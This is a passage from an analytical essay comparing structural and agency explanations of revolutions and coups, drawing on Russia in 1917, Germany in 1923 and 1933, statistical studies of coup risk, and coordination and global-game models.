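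Rabinowitch therefore has the better explanation of how the Provisional Government lost control of Petrograd. Pipes's argument is stronger for the last twenty-four hours, and Rabinowitch partly agrees with him there. In Rabinowitch's account, Lenin insisted on violence before the second congress of soviets opened to prevent the congress from forming a coalition in which moderate socialists had real influence. The plan worked. The Mensheviks and most Socialist Revolutionaries walked out in protest, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries refused at first to join a government, and Lenin formed an all-Bolshevik cabinet. This late decision by a few people had a large effect on who ruled Russia, but much less on the fall of the old government.

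### October without Lenin

Whether the October Revolution would have happened without Lenin depends on when he disappears. In the first scenario, he never returns from Switzerland in April. Most of the party's leaders in Petrograd, including Kamenev and Stalin, thought at the time that Russia was ready only for a democratic republic under middle-class leadership. When Lenin did return, he demanded that the party break with the government and that power pass to the soviets, and he won the argument within a month.

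Trotsky addressed this question directly, though it was awkward for a Marxist. He wrote that Lenin was a link in a chain of historical forces and did not create the revolution, but he also thought that without Lenin the party might have split, lost its way and missed its chance for years. The same chapter contains evidence for a milder conclusion. Bolshevik workers in Petrograd's Vyborg district were so angry with Kamenev and Stalin that they threatened to expel them, and the party had similar radicals almost everywhere in the provinces. Pressure for a change of course already existed. Lenin brought about that change in weeks, and as Trotsky said, the party might not have had much longer.

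The party would probably have been no worse off if Lenin had disappeared in September, because it ignored him throughout that month. More control over his colleagues might even have ruined him. According to Stalin, Lenin later acknowledged that they had been right to wait.

By the evening of 24 October, the Military Revolutionary Committee controlled the garrison, and the congress was due to open the next day with a large majority for a government of socialist parties. Rabinowitch thinks that an agreement on a broad socialist coalition was then all but certain. This is too confident, because the Mensheviks and the main body of the Socialist Revolutionaries had spent eight months refusing to govern without the liberals, and a coalition could easily have broken up over the war. Even without Lenin that night, the Provisional Government would probably have fallen within days, since Kerensky had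 almost no troops and the congress would have voted to replace him, but several parties might have inherited its power.

Trotsky's verdict became stronger with time. In his diary for 25 March 1935 he wrote that the October Revolution would have happened without him, provided that Lenin was there. If neither man had been in Petrograd, he had no doubt that the Bolshevik leaders would have prevented it. His biographer Isaac Deutscher, himself a Marxist, found this hard to reconcile with Trotsky's view of history and thought that other leaders might have filled the gap. Trotsky was also writing in exile while Stalin was removing him from the official history, and his verdict made him the most important figure after Lenin. Even so, it fits the record of April better than that of October, when the party's more cautious leaders judged better than Lenin what their followers would do.

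### July and October compared

Lenin compared July with September, holding the party and the city roughly constant. His comparison can be extended to October, when the rising succeeded.

| | July 1917 | October 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| The garrison | A few regiments rose, and neutral ones later helped the government | Most regiments accepted the Military Revolutionary Committee's commissars or stayed neutral |
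| The Petrograd Soviet | Its moderate leaders refused to take power | It had a Bolshevik majority |
| Help from the front | The approach of loyal troops broke the rising | Kerensky could find only about a thousand Cossacks |
| The Bolshevik leaders | Events dragged them in | They had voted for a rising but disagreed about its timing |
| How the action looked to soldiers | An attempt to force the Soviet's hand | A defence of the Soviet against Kerensky |

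The difference at the front probably mattered most, which supports Lenin's explanation of why July was too early. After October, Kerensky went to the northern front for help and returned with a force so small that the Bolsheviks turned it back outside the city within a week.

The party had grown stronger only in some ways by then. After July the government banned its soldiers' newspaper and arrested many of the Military Organisation's junior leaders. It also planned to send 100,000 unreliable soldiers away from Petrograd, but this largely failed because commanders at the front did not want them. The Bolsheviks recovered mainly because the summer offensive collapsed, the government continued the war, and Kornilov bore out their warnings about counter-revolution. They controlled none of these events, but they were well placed to benefit as the only major party that had not supported the war.

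But organisation changed too. Trotsky joined the party during the summer and led the Soviet by October. The Military Organisation's leaders, who had been reckless in June, had become so careful that one of them called the vote of 10 October premature. In July there was also nothing like the Military Revolutionary Committee, through which a party could give orders that soldiers regarded as the Soviet's. The change in conditions explains why such a committee could work, but somebody still had to set it up and use it. The Bolsheviks' tactics therefore deserve a real share of the credit, though the comparison does not show how large a share.

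### Germany in the autumn of 1923

The German Communists had studied the October Revolution closely, and in 1923 Germany faced a comparable crisis. French and Belgian troops had occupied the industrial Ruhr in January. The government printed money to pay the region's strikers, and by November a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. The Communist Party had almost 300,000 members. In late summer the leaders of the Communist International in Moscow, which directed Communist parties abroad, decided that a "German October" was possible and helped plan it.

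Under the plan, the Communists would join the left-wing Social Democrats who governed the state of Saxony, use their posts to arm the workers, and call a general strike when the army attacked. They entered the Saxon cabinet in October but obtained few weapons, and the army soon moved in. On 21 October the party's leader, Heinrich Brandler, asked a conference of workers' organisations in Chemnitz to call the strike. A Social Democratic minister threatened to walk out, the delegates sent the proposal to a committee, and Brandler called off the rising. Communists in Hamburg rose anyway on 23 October, for reasons that historians still dispute. Several hundred of them captured police stations in a surprise attack before dawn. Most of the city's workers did not join them, and about a hundred people died in the rising.

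Trotsky, who had pressed for the rising from Moscow, blamed its failure on weak leadership. Events at Chemnitz partly support him, since Brandler gave up without a fight. But Brandler had just learned that the allies on whom the plan depended would not act. The Hamburg rising was a small test of the bolder course, although an unfair one, because it had no support from the rest of the country.

The Bolsheviks, too, heard discouraging reports about the workers nine days before they took power. But they had the garrison's support, which the German Communists lacked. Petrograd's soldiers were conscripts who dreaded the front and elected their own committees. The German army of 1923, kept small by the peace treaty, consisted of 100,000 long-service volunteers and had no elected committees to challenge the officers. Better leadership in Chemnitz would not have changed the army within a few weeks.

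Two and a half weeks after the Chemnitz conference, Adolf Hitler, on the far right, also tried to seize power. His Nazi party had about 55,000 members, most of them in Bavaria. On the evening of 8 November his men surrounded a Munich beer hall where Gustav von Kahr, who ran the Bavarian government with emergency powers, was speaking. Hitler obtained promises of support at gunpoint from Kahr and the heads of the army and police in Bavaria. He had some reason to expect their cooperation, because all three had been discussing their own move against Berlin. Then Hitler left the hall, and his ally General Erich Ludendorff released the captives on their word of honour. They turned against the putsch at once. Around noon the next day about 2,000 marchers met a police cordon in the city centre, and the police opened fire. About twenty people died in the putsch, four of them policemen.

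The order of events casts doubt on the view that Hitler lost because of a mistake in technique, Ludendorff's release of the prisoners. The commander of the Munich garrison, Jakob von Danner, had begun calling in reinforcements before his superior, General Otto von Lossow, got away from the beer hall, and he treated Lossow's promise to Hitler as worthless. Holding Lossow longer might have caused confusion, but it would not have stopped the orders Danner had already given.

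Within three weeks, the same army and police had put down organised attempts from the far left and the far right, during one of the worst monetary collapses on record. The two groups had different leaders, ideas and plans, and each made serious mistakes that may explain why they lost so quickly. But economic misery had not stopped the soldiers and police from obeying orders, and neither group had found a way to do so.

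### Hitler's appointment in 1933

On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. The appointment was legal, so it was not a seizure of power in the strict sense, but what followed was closer to a self-coup. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, an emergency decree suspended basic rights, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March parliament voted 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it. The Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers were in the chamber during the vote.

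Changed conditions may explain why Hitler took power in 1933 after failing in 1923, since he had the same aims and some of the same lieutenants. The Depression had left six million people out of work, and since 1930 chancellors had governed mainly through presidential decrees because they lacked a majority in parliament. The men around President Hindenburg wanted a popular party to support an authoritarian government. Hitler had faced the army and police from outside the state in 1923, but in 1933 Hindenburg appointed him to lead the government.

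The party's organisation also changed between the two dates, though. It had grown to about 850,000 members, with a private army several times larger than the official one. After Munich, Hitler had also decided to gain office through elections, while keeping the stormtroopers as a threat. Because the party's strength, its strategy, the economy and the elite all changed, comparing the two dates alone cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

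In July 1932 the Nazis won 37.3 per cent of the vote. In November they fell to 33.1 per cent, losing two million votes, and the party was short of money and quarrelling. Yet Hitler was chancellor within three months. Neither the economy nor the party's organisation had changed enough in so short a time to account for his appointment, but the attitude of a few people close to the president had. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, wanted revenge on his successor, Kurt von Schleicher, and persuaded President Hindenburg that conservatives could control Hitler in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. The historian Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), followed the events of January 1933 almost day by day and concluded that different choices by these men could have kept Hitler out of office.

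Turner's account treats agency as decisive, but mainly the agency of people who already held power or could influence the president. The Nazis' organisation mattered because it had won the votes that made Papen's bargain worth offering. Nobody would have offered Hitler that bargain in 1923, when the party had 55,000 members.

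## Statistics on where and when coups are attempted

The histories of Russia and Germany show how particular attempts unfolded, but not why some countries have so many more attempts than others. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses Powell and Thyne's list, reports 23 attempts in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984, about two every three years, and none in South Africa since 1950. An account that attributes coups mainly to skilful plotters would have to explain why Bolivia had so many of them.

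### How a regression estimates coup risk

The usual dataset has one row for each country in each year. One column records whether anyone attempted a coup, and the others record things that might matter, such as income or the number of recent coups. A logistic regression finds the weights that best fit this record, in an equation of the form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × income + c × recent coups + …

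Here p is the chance of a coup in a given country and year, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. Each weight shows how the odds change when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Income usually enters as a logarithm, so doubling it changes the odds by the same proportion in a poor country as in a rich one.

In one such model, which Belkin and Schofer fitted to data for 1960 to 2000, the weight on coups in the previous ten years was 0.576, so each recent coup multiplied the odds of another by about 1.8. If a country would otherwise have a 4 per cent chance of a coup this year, one recent coup raises it to about 7 per cent and two to nearly 12 per cent.

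These weights describe correlations, which may not be causal. The economist Erik Meyersson points out that weak institutions, social conflict and economic crises can all raise the risk of a coup and also hold back a country's development. Poverty could therefore be correlated with coups without causing them. A regression can adjust for such factors only if somebody has measured them.

### Poverty and the coup trap

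Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that governments of poor countries were much more likely to fall to a coup, and that each coup made another more likely. Because coups might also keep a country poor, they estimated the effects in both directions. They found little sign that coups slowed income growth, so the trap they described is mainly the tendency of one coup to lead to another.

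The Globalist, apparently describing this study, reports that each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. Belkin and Schofer later rebuilt the model almost exactly with newer data, and their estimates imply that a doubling cuts the odds by about 25 per cent. When they added their own measure of structural risk, the reduction fell to about 15 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of poverty probably comes from the weak institutions that poor countries tend to have.

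A recent recession may raise the risk of a coup attempt more than long-standing poverty does. Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, found that a recession in the previous year raised the chance of an attempt by 47 per cent on average, which would take a 4 per cent risk to 5.9 per cent. The level of income had only a weak effect. In their model, people cannot observe a dictator's policies directly, so they judge him by the economy's recent performance. A recession is a trigger under Belkin and Schofer's definitions, so this result helps explain when coups happen as well as where.

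*The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq, 2026) provides the longest record of the coup trap, covering more than 320 coups in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014. Slightly fewer than half removed the president. Lehoucq argues that countries fall into the trap because of their formal and informal rules of political competition. Six countries got out of it. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a way back to elections. Rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

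These escapes support Lawson's point that structure partly results from earlier choices, since politicians in six countries deliberately changed the rules of competition.

### France, Syria and the measurement of risk

A count of recent coups would have given France and Syria the same score in the 1990s, although they had avoided coups for opposite reasons. Syria had suffered very frequent coups in the 1950s and 1960s, and they stopped only after Hafez al-Assad seized power in 1970. He filled the army with men from his own community, rewarded loyalty, and set rival forces to watch one another. In France, established civilian institutions already left soldiers little opportunity. (When the Assad family finally lost power in December 2024, it was to rebels and not to its own officers.)

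Belkin and Schofer therefore built an index of structural risk. From their list of 21 causes they kept three that change slowly, that they could measure in every country, and that earlier research had firmly linked to coups. They measured civil society by a country's memberships in international non-governmental organisations, and legitimacy by how open and well organised its political competition was. They also noted whether it had had a successful coup in the past ten years. After putting all three on a common scale, they combined them:

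coup risk = recent coup − strength of civil society − legitimacy

Civil society belongs in the index because organised people can refuse to obey coup leaders. In March 1920, a general strike helped defeat Wolfgang Kapp's putsch in Berlin. Recent coups also belong in the index because they make the illegal removal of governments seem normal and damage the courts and parliaments that might prevent another coup.

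The table divides the 5,463 country-years in their data, from 167 states, into four groups by risk score.

| Risk score | Country-years | Coups and attempts | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,366 | 7 | 195 years |
| Second quarter | 1,365 | 46 | 30 years |
| Third quarter | 1,363 | 76 | 18 years |
| Highest quarter | 1,369 | 198 | 7 years |

France had the lowest average score of any country. Belkin and Schofer recorded no attempts there in 41 years, although four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 in a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle. Adding that revolt would hardly change the pattern. Even without it, the seven attempts recorded in the safest quarter suggest that triggers can produce a coup without structural causes, though very rarely.

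In data on 124 countries from 1966 to 1986, governments with higher scores on the index had divided their armed forces into more rival organisations, whereas governments with more recent coups had divided them less. One would expect this if some rulers in countries at high risk of coups, such as Assad, had successfully protected themselves, though Belkin and Schofer accept that other explanations are possible.

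However, the test is less independent than it looks, because the index was expected to correlate with coups. Its three components were chosen partly because earlier studies had found that each was correlated with coups, and many of those studies covered the same countries and years.

### Three million regressions

By 2016 scholars had proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and each study used its own selection. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 of these factors to see which results depended on the other variables in the model. It used monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, covering 465 coup attempts. The researchers put seven commonly used variables into every regression, added the factor they were testing, and then tried every combination of up to three others, which took more than three million regressions. They called a factor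 robust if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

Slow growth, a previous coup and several signs of turmoil and repression, including government crises, purges and general strikes, all passed the test. The average estimate implies that growth ten percentage points lower in one year raises the chance of an attempt by about 0.15 percentage points in each month of the next, or nearly two points over the whole year. Countries with secure property rights or democratic neighbours had fewer attempts. To the authors' surprise, so did countries with fast-growing populations.

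Income, democracy and every measure of the military, including coup-proofing, failed the test. Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing such a demanding test does not prove that a factor has no effect. Still, the result weakens the claim that poverty itself causes coups.

Gassebner and colleagues' second set of regressions tests the coup trap. Bolivia's coups may have caused one another, or some lasting, unmeasured weakness may have caused them all. These regressions compare each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it. Whether a country had ever had a coup was then no longer a robust predictor, but this result is hard to interpret because that status can change only once in a country's history. The time since the last coup still mattered in most of the regressions, which suggests that a coup itself affects the risk of another and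 that permanent differences between countries explain only part of the pattern.

The results on turmoil need more caution. The data count crises, purges and strikes by year, so a recorded purge may have followed a failed coup that year instead of provoking it. Belkin and Schofer left most triggers out of their own model partly for this reason. Even a purge that came before a coup attempt could have been a president's response to a plot he had discovered.

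Democracy may have failed the test because Gassebner and colleagues recorded it as a yes or no, which could easily miss a higher risk of coups between the two extremes. *Coups*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, gives a reason to expect that pattern. It extends selectorate theory, which holds that leaders survive by satisfying a winning coalition, the people whose support they need. If the coalition is tiny, each member can receive large private rewards. Each share shrinks as the coalition grows, but the leader does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads and reliable courts, only once the coalition is large. Members are therefore worst off in a small or medium-sized coalition, and *Coups* (2025) identifies this as one of the structural conditions that make a coup likely.

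### Whether coups are contagious

Sub-Saharan Africa had five coups in the first two months of 1966, and politicians often warn that one coup will set off others. An influential 1975 study by Li and Thompson found that coups spread within regions, but it did not adjust for the fact that some regions and periods have more coups than others. If coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a coup in Latin America is ten times as likely to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if the two are unrelated.

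*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) adjusted for both region and time. It used the same method of running every combination, and looked for contagion within regions and between neighbours, allies, trading partners and countries that share a language. Of nearly 1.2 million regressions using data from 1950 to 2010, only 2.1 per cent showed a statistically significant increase in coup attempts after coups elsewhere, which is roughly the share that chance alone would produce.

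Protests and transitions to democracy did spread between countries, unlike coups. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to who has to act. Strangers in a crowd need a public event to show them that others are ready, and a revolution in a neighbouring country can provide one. A few officers can talk to each other directly. Above all, they need to know whether their own army will obey, and they cannot learn that from a foreign coup. After successful coups elsewhere in its region, a country had slightly fewer coups itself. Governments may take foreign coups as a warning, since they also tended to divide their armies further in the years afterwards.

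The political scientist Naunihal Singh also calls contagion a myth in a 2022 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*. Miller and colleagues' data end before the series of coups that began in Mali in 2020, so those could be an exception. But Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger also shared an insurgency and weak governments, which any claim of contagion there has to take into account.

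### Forecasting as a test

Forecasts avoid the problem of hindsight, because the forecaster has to commit to a number before anyone knows the outcome.

Jack Goldstone, who had proposed the index of three pressures, later led a project of this kind for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), he and his colleagues tried to predict two years ahead which countries would have a civil war or a sudden collapse of their political order. Their model used only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and official discrimination against minorities. It distinguished unstable countries from stable ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The type of government was the strongest predictor, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were the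 most fragile.

That is a real success for structural theory, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a model gives a warning before 80 per cent of coup attempts (its sensitivity) and correctly gives none in 80 per cent of the years without an attempt (its specificity). With attempts in 4 per cent of country-years, 1,000 country-years contain 40 attempts. The model warns of 32 of them. But it also gives false warnings in 192 of the 960 quiet years. Of its 224 warnings, 32 are right, or one in seven. In general:

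share of warnings that are right = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

With the same 80 per cent accuracy, the answer depends heavily on how common attempts are.

| What the model is forecasting | Rate of attempts | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| A test sample with three stable countries for every unstable one | 25 per cent | 57 per cent |
| An average country-year since 1950 | 4 per cent | 14 per cent |
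| An average country-year in the 2010s | 1.1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| A single month, at 4 per cent a year | 0.33 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

The last row shows the difficulty that faced CoupCast, a project begun at the American foundation One Earth Future that published monthly estimates of coup risk. Even a good monthly model's warnings will nearly always be wrong if people treat them as predictions that a coup is about to happen.

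The warnings are still useful to somebody deciding where to send diplomats. In the example, a country with a warning has a 14 per cent chance of a coup attempt that year, compared with about 1 per cent for a country without one.

Belkin and Schofer's fullest model identified 67 per cent of the years with a coup attempt, and 22 per cent of its warnings were correct. A count of recent coups alone identified 35 per cent of those years. The fullest model also identified about three-quarters of first attempts, in countries with no earlier coup since 1945, which a count of past coups cannot do. But Belkin and Schofer tested the model on the same data they had used to fit it, so it would probably have done worse on new cases.

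Lehoucq's model predicts 80 per cent of the successful coups in his data. That figure means little without the number of false positives, because a model that predicted a coup every year would predict them all. About half of the coups it missed came in the early twentieth century, when officers were reviving the military coup as a way of replacing presidents. The rest grew out of fierce struggles between presidents and legislatures, often between left and right.

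### Why timing is hard to predict

Structural models are much better at identifying dangerous countries than dangerous years. Even in the riskiest quarter of Belkin and Schofer's data, somebody attempted a coup in only about 13 per cent of the years. A model can miss the date of a coup for several reasons, and only some of them involve the plotters, so this difference does not show that structure determines where coups happen and plotters determine when.

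Missing data must cause some of the error. Nobody can measure officers' grievances or an army's cohesion for every country and year, and Belkin and Schofer note that nearly every army has aggrieved officers anyway. If missing data were the whole problem, better measurements would steadily improve the forecasts. Monthly figures have helped a little, and studies of rainfall and temperature add data on shocks whose dates are known exactly.

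Chance also plays a part. The patrol that stopped Lenin on the evening of 24 October 1917 took him for a drunk, which no dataset could have included. A forecast of 13 per cent is not disproved when a country has no coup attempt. It can be tested by checking whether attempts occurred in about 13 per cent of all the countries that received a similar forecast. A model could pass this test perfectly without ever predicting the correct month of an attempt.

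Secrecy also contributes to forecasting error. Presidents can read the same warning signs as scholars, and a president who saw a coup coming would arrest the plotters or raise the army's pay before it began. The attempts that go ahead are therefore disproportionately those that the government did not foresee, and forecasters usually know less than the government does. This part of the error comes from deliberate action by both rulers and plotters, and it would exist even if every group of plotters were equally skilled.

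Unpredictable timing is therefore poor evidence for the strong view of agency, and predictable timing would not refute it, since a disciplined party might strike at the same moment any observer would choose.

False alarms offer a better test, because conditions seemed to favour a coup but the government survived. In his false alarms, Lehoucq found an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely expected the president to fall. He concludes that both the prowess of those involved and luck, Machiavelli's *virtù* and *fortuna*, help to explain when coups succeed. This is some of the best statistical support for agency, since the model gives these countries and years similar risks. But a fair comparison would have to judge the plotters' skill by what they did before the outcome was known.

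## Models and experiments on how people choose sides

Luck and skill may explain why some of the governments in Lehoucq's false alarms survived. Another possible explanation is that people deciding whether to rebel watch one another, so a small difference in who moves first can change what everybody else does. In formal models of this process, both structural conditions and the actions of a few people can affect the outcome. Experimenters have tested parts of these models.

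### Thresholds and cascades

Police are less likely to catch any one rioter when the crowd is large. Granovetter (1978) therefore described each person by a threshold, the share of a group that must already be taking part before they join. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses thresholds to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. People had hidden their dislike of the Communist governments, so nobody knew how many others shared it. In Kuran's theory, people have low thresholds if they hate the regime and have little fear of showing it.

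The first two rows of the table are Kuran's example of a society of ten people.

| Thresholds (per cent) | Average | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 10 for all ten people | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, one person protests whatever the others do. That is 10 per cent of the society, but the next person needs to see 20 per cent protesting before joining, so the protest stops there. In the second row, the next person needs to see only 10 per cent, and so joins. That brings in the third person, and the chain reaction, or cascade, continues until nine people are protesting. Pollsters could hardly tell the two societies apart, even though only the second has a revolution.

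The other rows show how much a small group can add. In the third row, as in the second, somebody has won over the second person, but the protest stops at two because the third person is more cautious. Everyone in the last row is nearly ready to rebel, but nobody will go first. A single committed activist among them would bring out all ten. The potential effect of organised agency therefore depends on everyone else's thresholds, which result largely from structural conditions such as repression and poverty.

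Expectations can also have the same effect as a changed threshold. If everyone in the first row were convinced that nine people would protest, nine would, because only the last person needs a bigger crowd. The same ten people can therefore settle at either one protester or nine.

The example exaggerates how much one person matters in a large country. Each of Kuran's ten people represents a tenth of the population, so the equivalent change in a country of ten million would involve a million people. Individuals matter far more in a small group, such as the few dozen officers who command the troops around a capital.

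Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans in early 1990, asking whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually exaggerate how well they foresaw events, so the true surprise may have been greater. The survey supports the idea that people misjudged one another, but it does not measure their thresholds.

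Nobody can observe thresholds before a revolution, which makes the theory hard to refute. A defender of the theory can attribute a hated government's survival to a gap in the thresholds, and its fall to somebody filling that gap. Kuran (1989) made a similar complaint about his rivals, writing that once a revolution has exposed a society's hidden conflicts, almost any writer can use them to build an explanation that fits almost any social theory.

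### An officer's choice

An officer who learns of a coup in progress faces a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he or she expects the others to do. Suppose the outcomes are worth the following to the officer:

| | The plotters win | The plotters lose |
|---|---|---|
| Join the plotters | 1 | −4 |
| Stay loyal | −1 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the plotters win. Joining is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, and staying loyal is worth −p. Joining is better when 5p − 4 is greater than −p, that is, when p is greater than two thirds. If these payoffs already include officers' feelings about the president, an officer who hates the president but gives the plotters a 60 per cent chance will stay loyal, and one who rather likes the president but gives them a 70 per cent chance will join.

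The two-thirds rule depends on the punishments. If the government makes failure worse for rebels, at −10 instead of −4, the officer needs an 83 per cent chance of success to join. If the plotters threaten loyal officers with −4 instead of −1, a 44 per cent chance is enough. Either threat works only if officers believe that whoever makes it will be able to carry it out.

Suppose ten such officers command the capital's garrison and the plotters win if six join. If all ten expect the others to join, each is sure of victory and joins, but if all ten expect the others to stay loyal, each stays loyal. Their pay, grievances and weapons are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

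This is why it matters whether news is public. An officer who hears privately that the president has fled may believe it, but does not know whether the other nine have heard it. If the news is on the radio, each officer knows that the others have heard it too and are making the same calculation. Naunihal Singh has found signs of this reasoning in real coups. But a broadcast does not guarantee success. Soldiers took over Benin's state broadcaster in December 2025, and their coup still failed.

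### How global games bring structure back

If both outcomes are possible in the same garrison, structural conditions seem to explain very little. They explain more in global games, which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. These are coordination games in which each person has slightly different private information about the situation. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) sets out the version that economists apply to revolts and coups.

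In that version, a regime's strength is the share of potential rebels who must join to bring it down. If officers know the strength exactly, and it is more than none of them but less than all, the regime could either survive or fall. Suppose instead that each officer has only a private estimate, usually close but slightly wrong. Officers who think the regime is about to collapse by itself will join whatever the others do. Those with slightly higher estimates realise that some colleagues probably have these very low ones and will join, so they join too, and the same reasoning extends to officers with still higher estimates. Officers who think the regime is unbeatable stay loyal, and similar reasoning spreads from them to officers with lower estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and officers join if their estimate is below it and stay loyal if it is above.

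An officer exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether colleagues are more or less optimistic, and so considers any share of them, from none to all, equally likely to join. If the regime falls when a third of the officers join, the chance that at least a third will do so is two thirds, which is exactly what the officer in the table requires. The coup therefore succeeds if the plotters need less than a third of the officers, and fails if they need more. With the harsher punishment of −10, the cut-off drops to a sixth.

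Both sides of the dispute can find support in this result. The regime's strength and the punishments now determine the outcome, as a structuralist would expect. But a regime that would fall if half its officers rebelled is safe, even if all of them would be better off without it, because they cannot rely on one another. Near the cut-off, a small change in strength still reverses the outcome. Anything that let plotters succeed with fewer people, as some writers expect advanced AI to do, would have the same effect as weakening the regime.

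The result also requires private information to be accurate enough relative to public information. When a public signal is much more accurate than any officer's private estimate, officers can again coordinate on either outcome, so plotters and rulers have good reason to compete over public information.

### Propaganda, protest and violence as signals

Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models a regime that can secretly make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know it exaggerates but not by how much. If each source of information is very accurate, the regime can become harder to overthrow, because citizens rely on those sources and the regime biases them all in the same direction. If there are more sources, controlling them costs more and the regime usually becomes easier to overthrow. The exception is when control has large economies of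 scale, for example if one office can censor every newspaper for almost the same cost as censoring one.

*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a ruler who can take a public step to make an attack less attractive. In the model, having this option helps a strong ruler but harms a weak one when people's private information is fairly poor.

Andrew Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017) applies this approach to coups. As Baker and colleagues describe it, beliefs about how durable the regime is and what others will do affect whether an attempt succeeds. An attempt can also change those beliefs. Soldiers who hear that a coup has begun learn that somebody close to the government thought it was weak enough to attack, which can make them more likely to support the coup.

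In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, Casper and Tyson (2014) modelled the link between protests and coups. A big protest shows all members of the elite at once that many citizens are dissatisfied. Because each knows that the others have seen it, they "overreact", giving the protest more weight than its information alone would justify. Casper and Tyson expected the effect to be stronger where the press is free to report protests, and their statistics on coups supported this. Like Huntington's theory, their model fits Madagascar's coup in 2025 better than Guinea-Bissau's, which did not follow mass protests.

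Debray's idea that a small motor can start a larger one also has a formal version in Bueno de Mesquita (2010), *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, where a vanguard uses violence to persuade people that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has two equilibria, or self-consistent patterns of behaviour. A revolution may occur in only one of them, and there structural factors affect how many people are likely to join. Two countries with the same poverty and repression could therefore differ because people in one of them expect a rising to be possible. The model does not explain how a country moves from one pattern to the other, a change that Guevara claimed guerrillas could bring about.

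### A global game fitted to real coups

Baker and colleagues fitted a global game to the Cline Center's record of coups, using 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021. In their model, the benefits of a coup determine whether anyone attempts it, and the benefits and the regime's strength together determine whether it succeeds. Higher income, faster growth, more democracy and a longer-lasting regime were all associated with fewer attempts, but they had little measurable relation to success. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation reduced the number of coups by about 7 per cent.

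This supports treating attempts and successes as separate questions, but less strongly than it appears to. Baker and colleagues assumed that a regime's strength has no effect on whether anyone attempts a coup, so their simulations could not have shown such an effect. Real plotters presumably consider how strong the government is. The estimates for success also come from far fewer observations, about 400 in the main version, so they could easily have missed real effects.

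They also compared coups by how much support each had. Popular attempts succeeded 71 times out of 82, or 87 per cent. All 198 conspiracies failed, but that proves little, because the Cline Center counts as conspiracies only plots that were stopped before anyone carried them out. The success rate of popular attempts is more informative, though people may also join a coup because it is already winning.

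### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, experimenters can control what people know and what they stand to gain. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, put people in groups of 15 and had them choose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky one that paid off only if enough others in the group also chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the true state of the game, which determined the size of the reward and how many people had to take the risk. In others each person saw only a private estimate of it.

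More than nine in ten participants behaved as if they had a cut-off, taking the risk only when their information was good enough. When the experimenters changed the payments, the cut-offs moved in the direction the theory predicts. But people took the risk more readily than the theory predicts, and public information made groups somewhat bolder without making them much less predictable. The experiment therefore supports the idea of cut-offs better than it supports the theory's sharp contrast between public and private information.

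Later experiments have given less support to global games. Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the accuracy of private information and found that cut-offs moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. People were too optimistic about what others would do when their information was very accurate, and too pessimistic when it was poor. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinemann that found only limited support for the theory. They also cite one by Helland and others (2021), in which a simpler account, where people think only a step or two ahead about one another, often fitted better.

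Threshold models have done better. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gave groups a habit that gradually became worse for most members, while anyone who broke with it alone paid a penalty. In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the habit. Many groups kept the habit when it harmed them, but most of these abandoned it once the experimenters helped members see that they would all gain from changing. The experimenters had set the payoffs, however, so they knew roughly what the thresholds were, and nobody has that information about an army.

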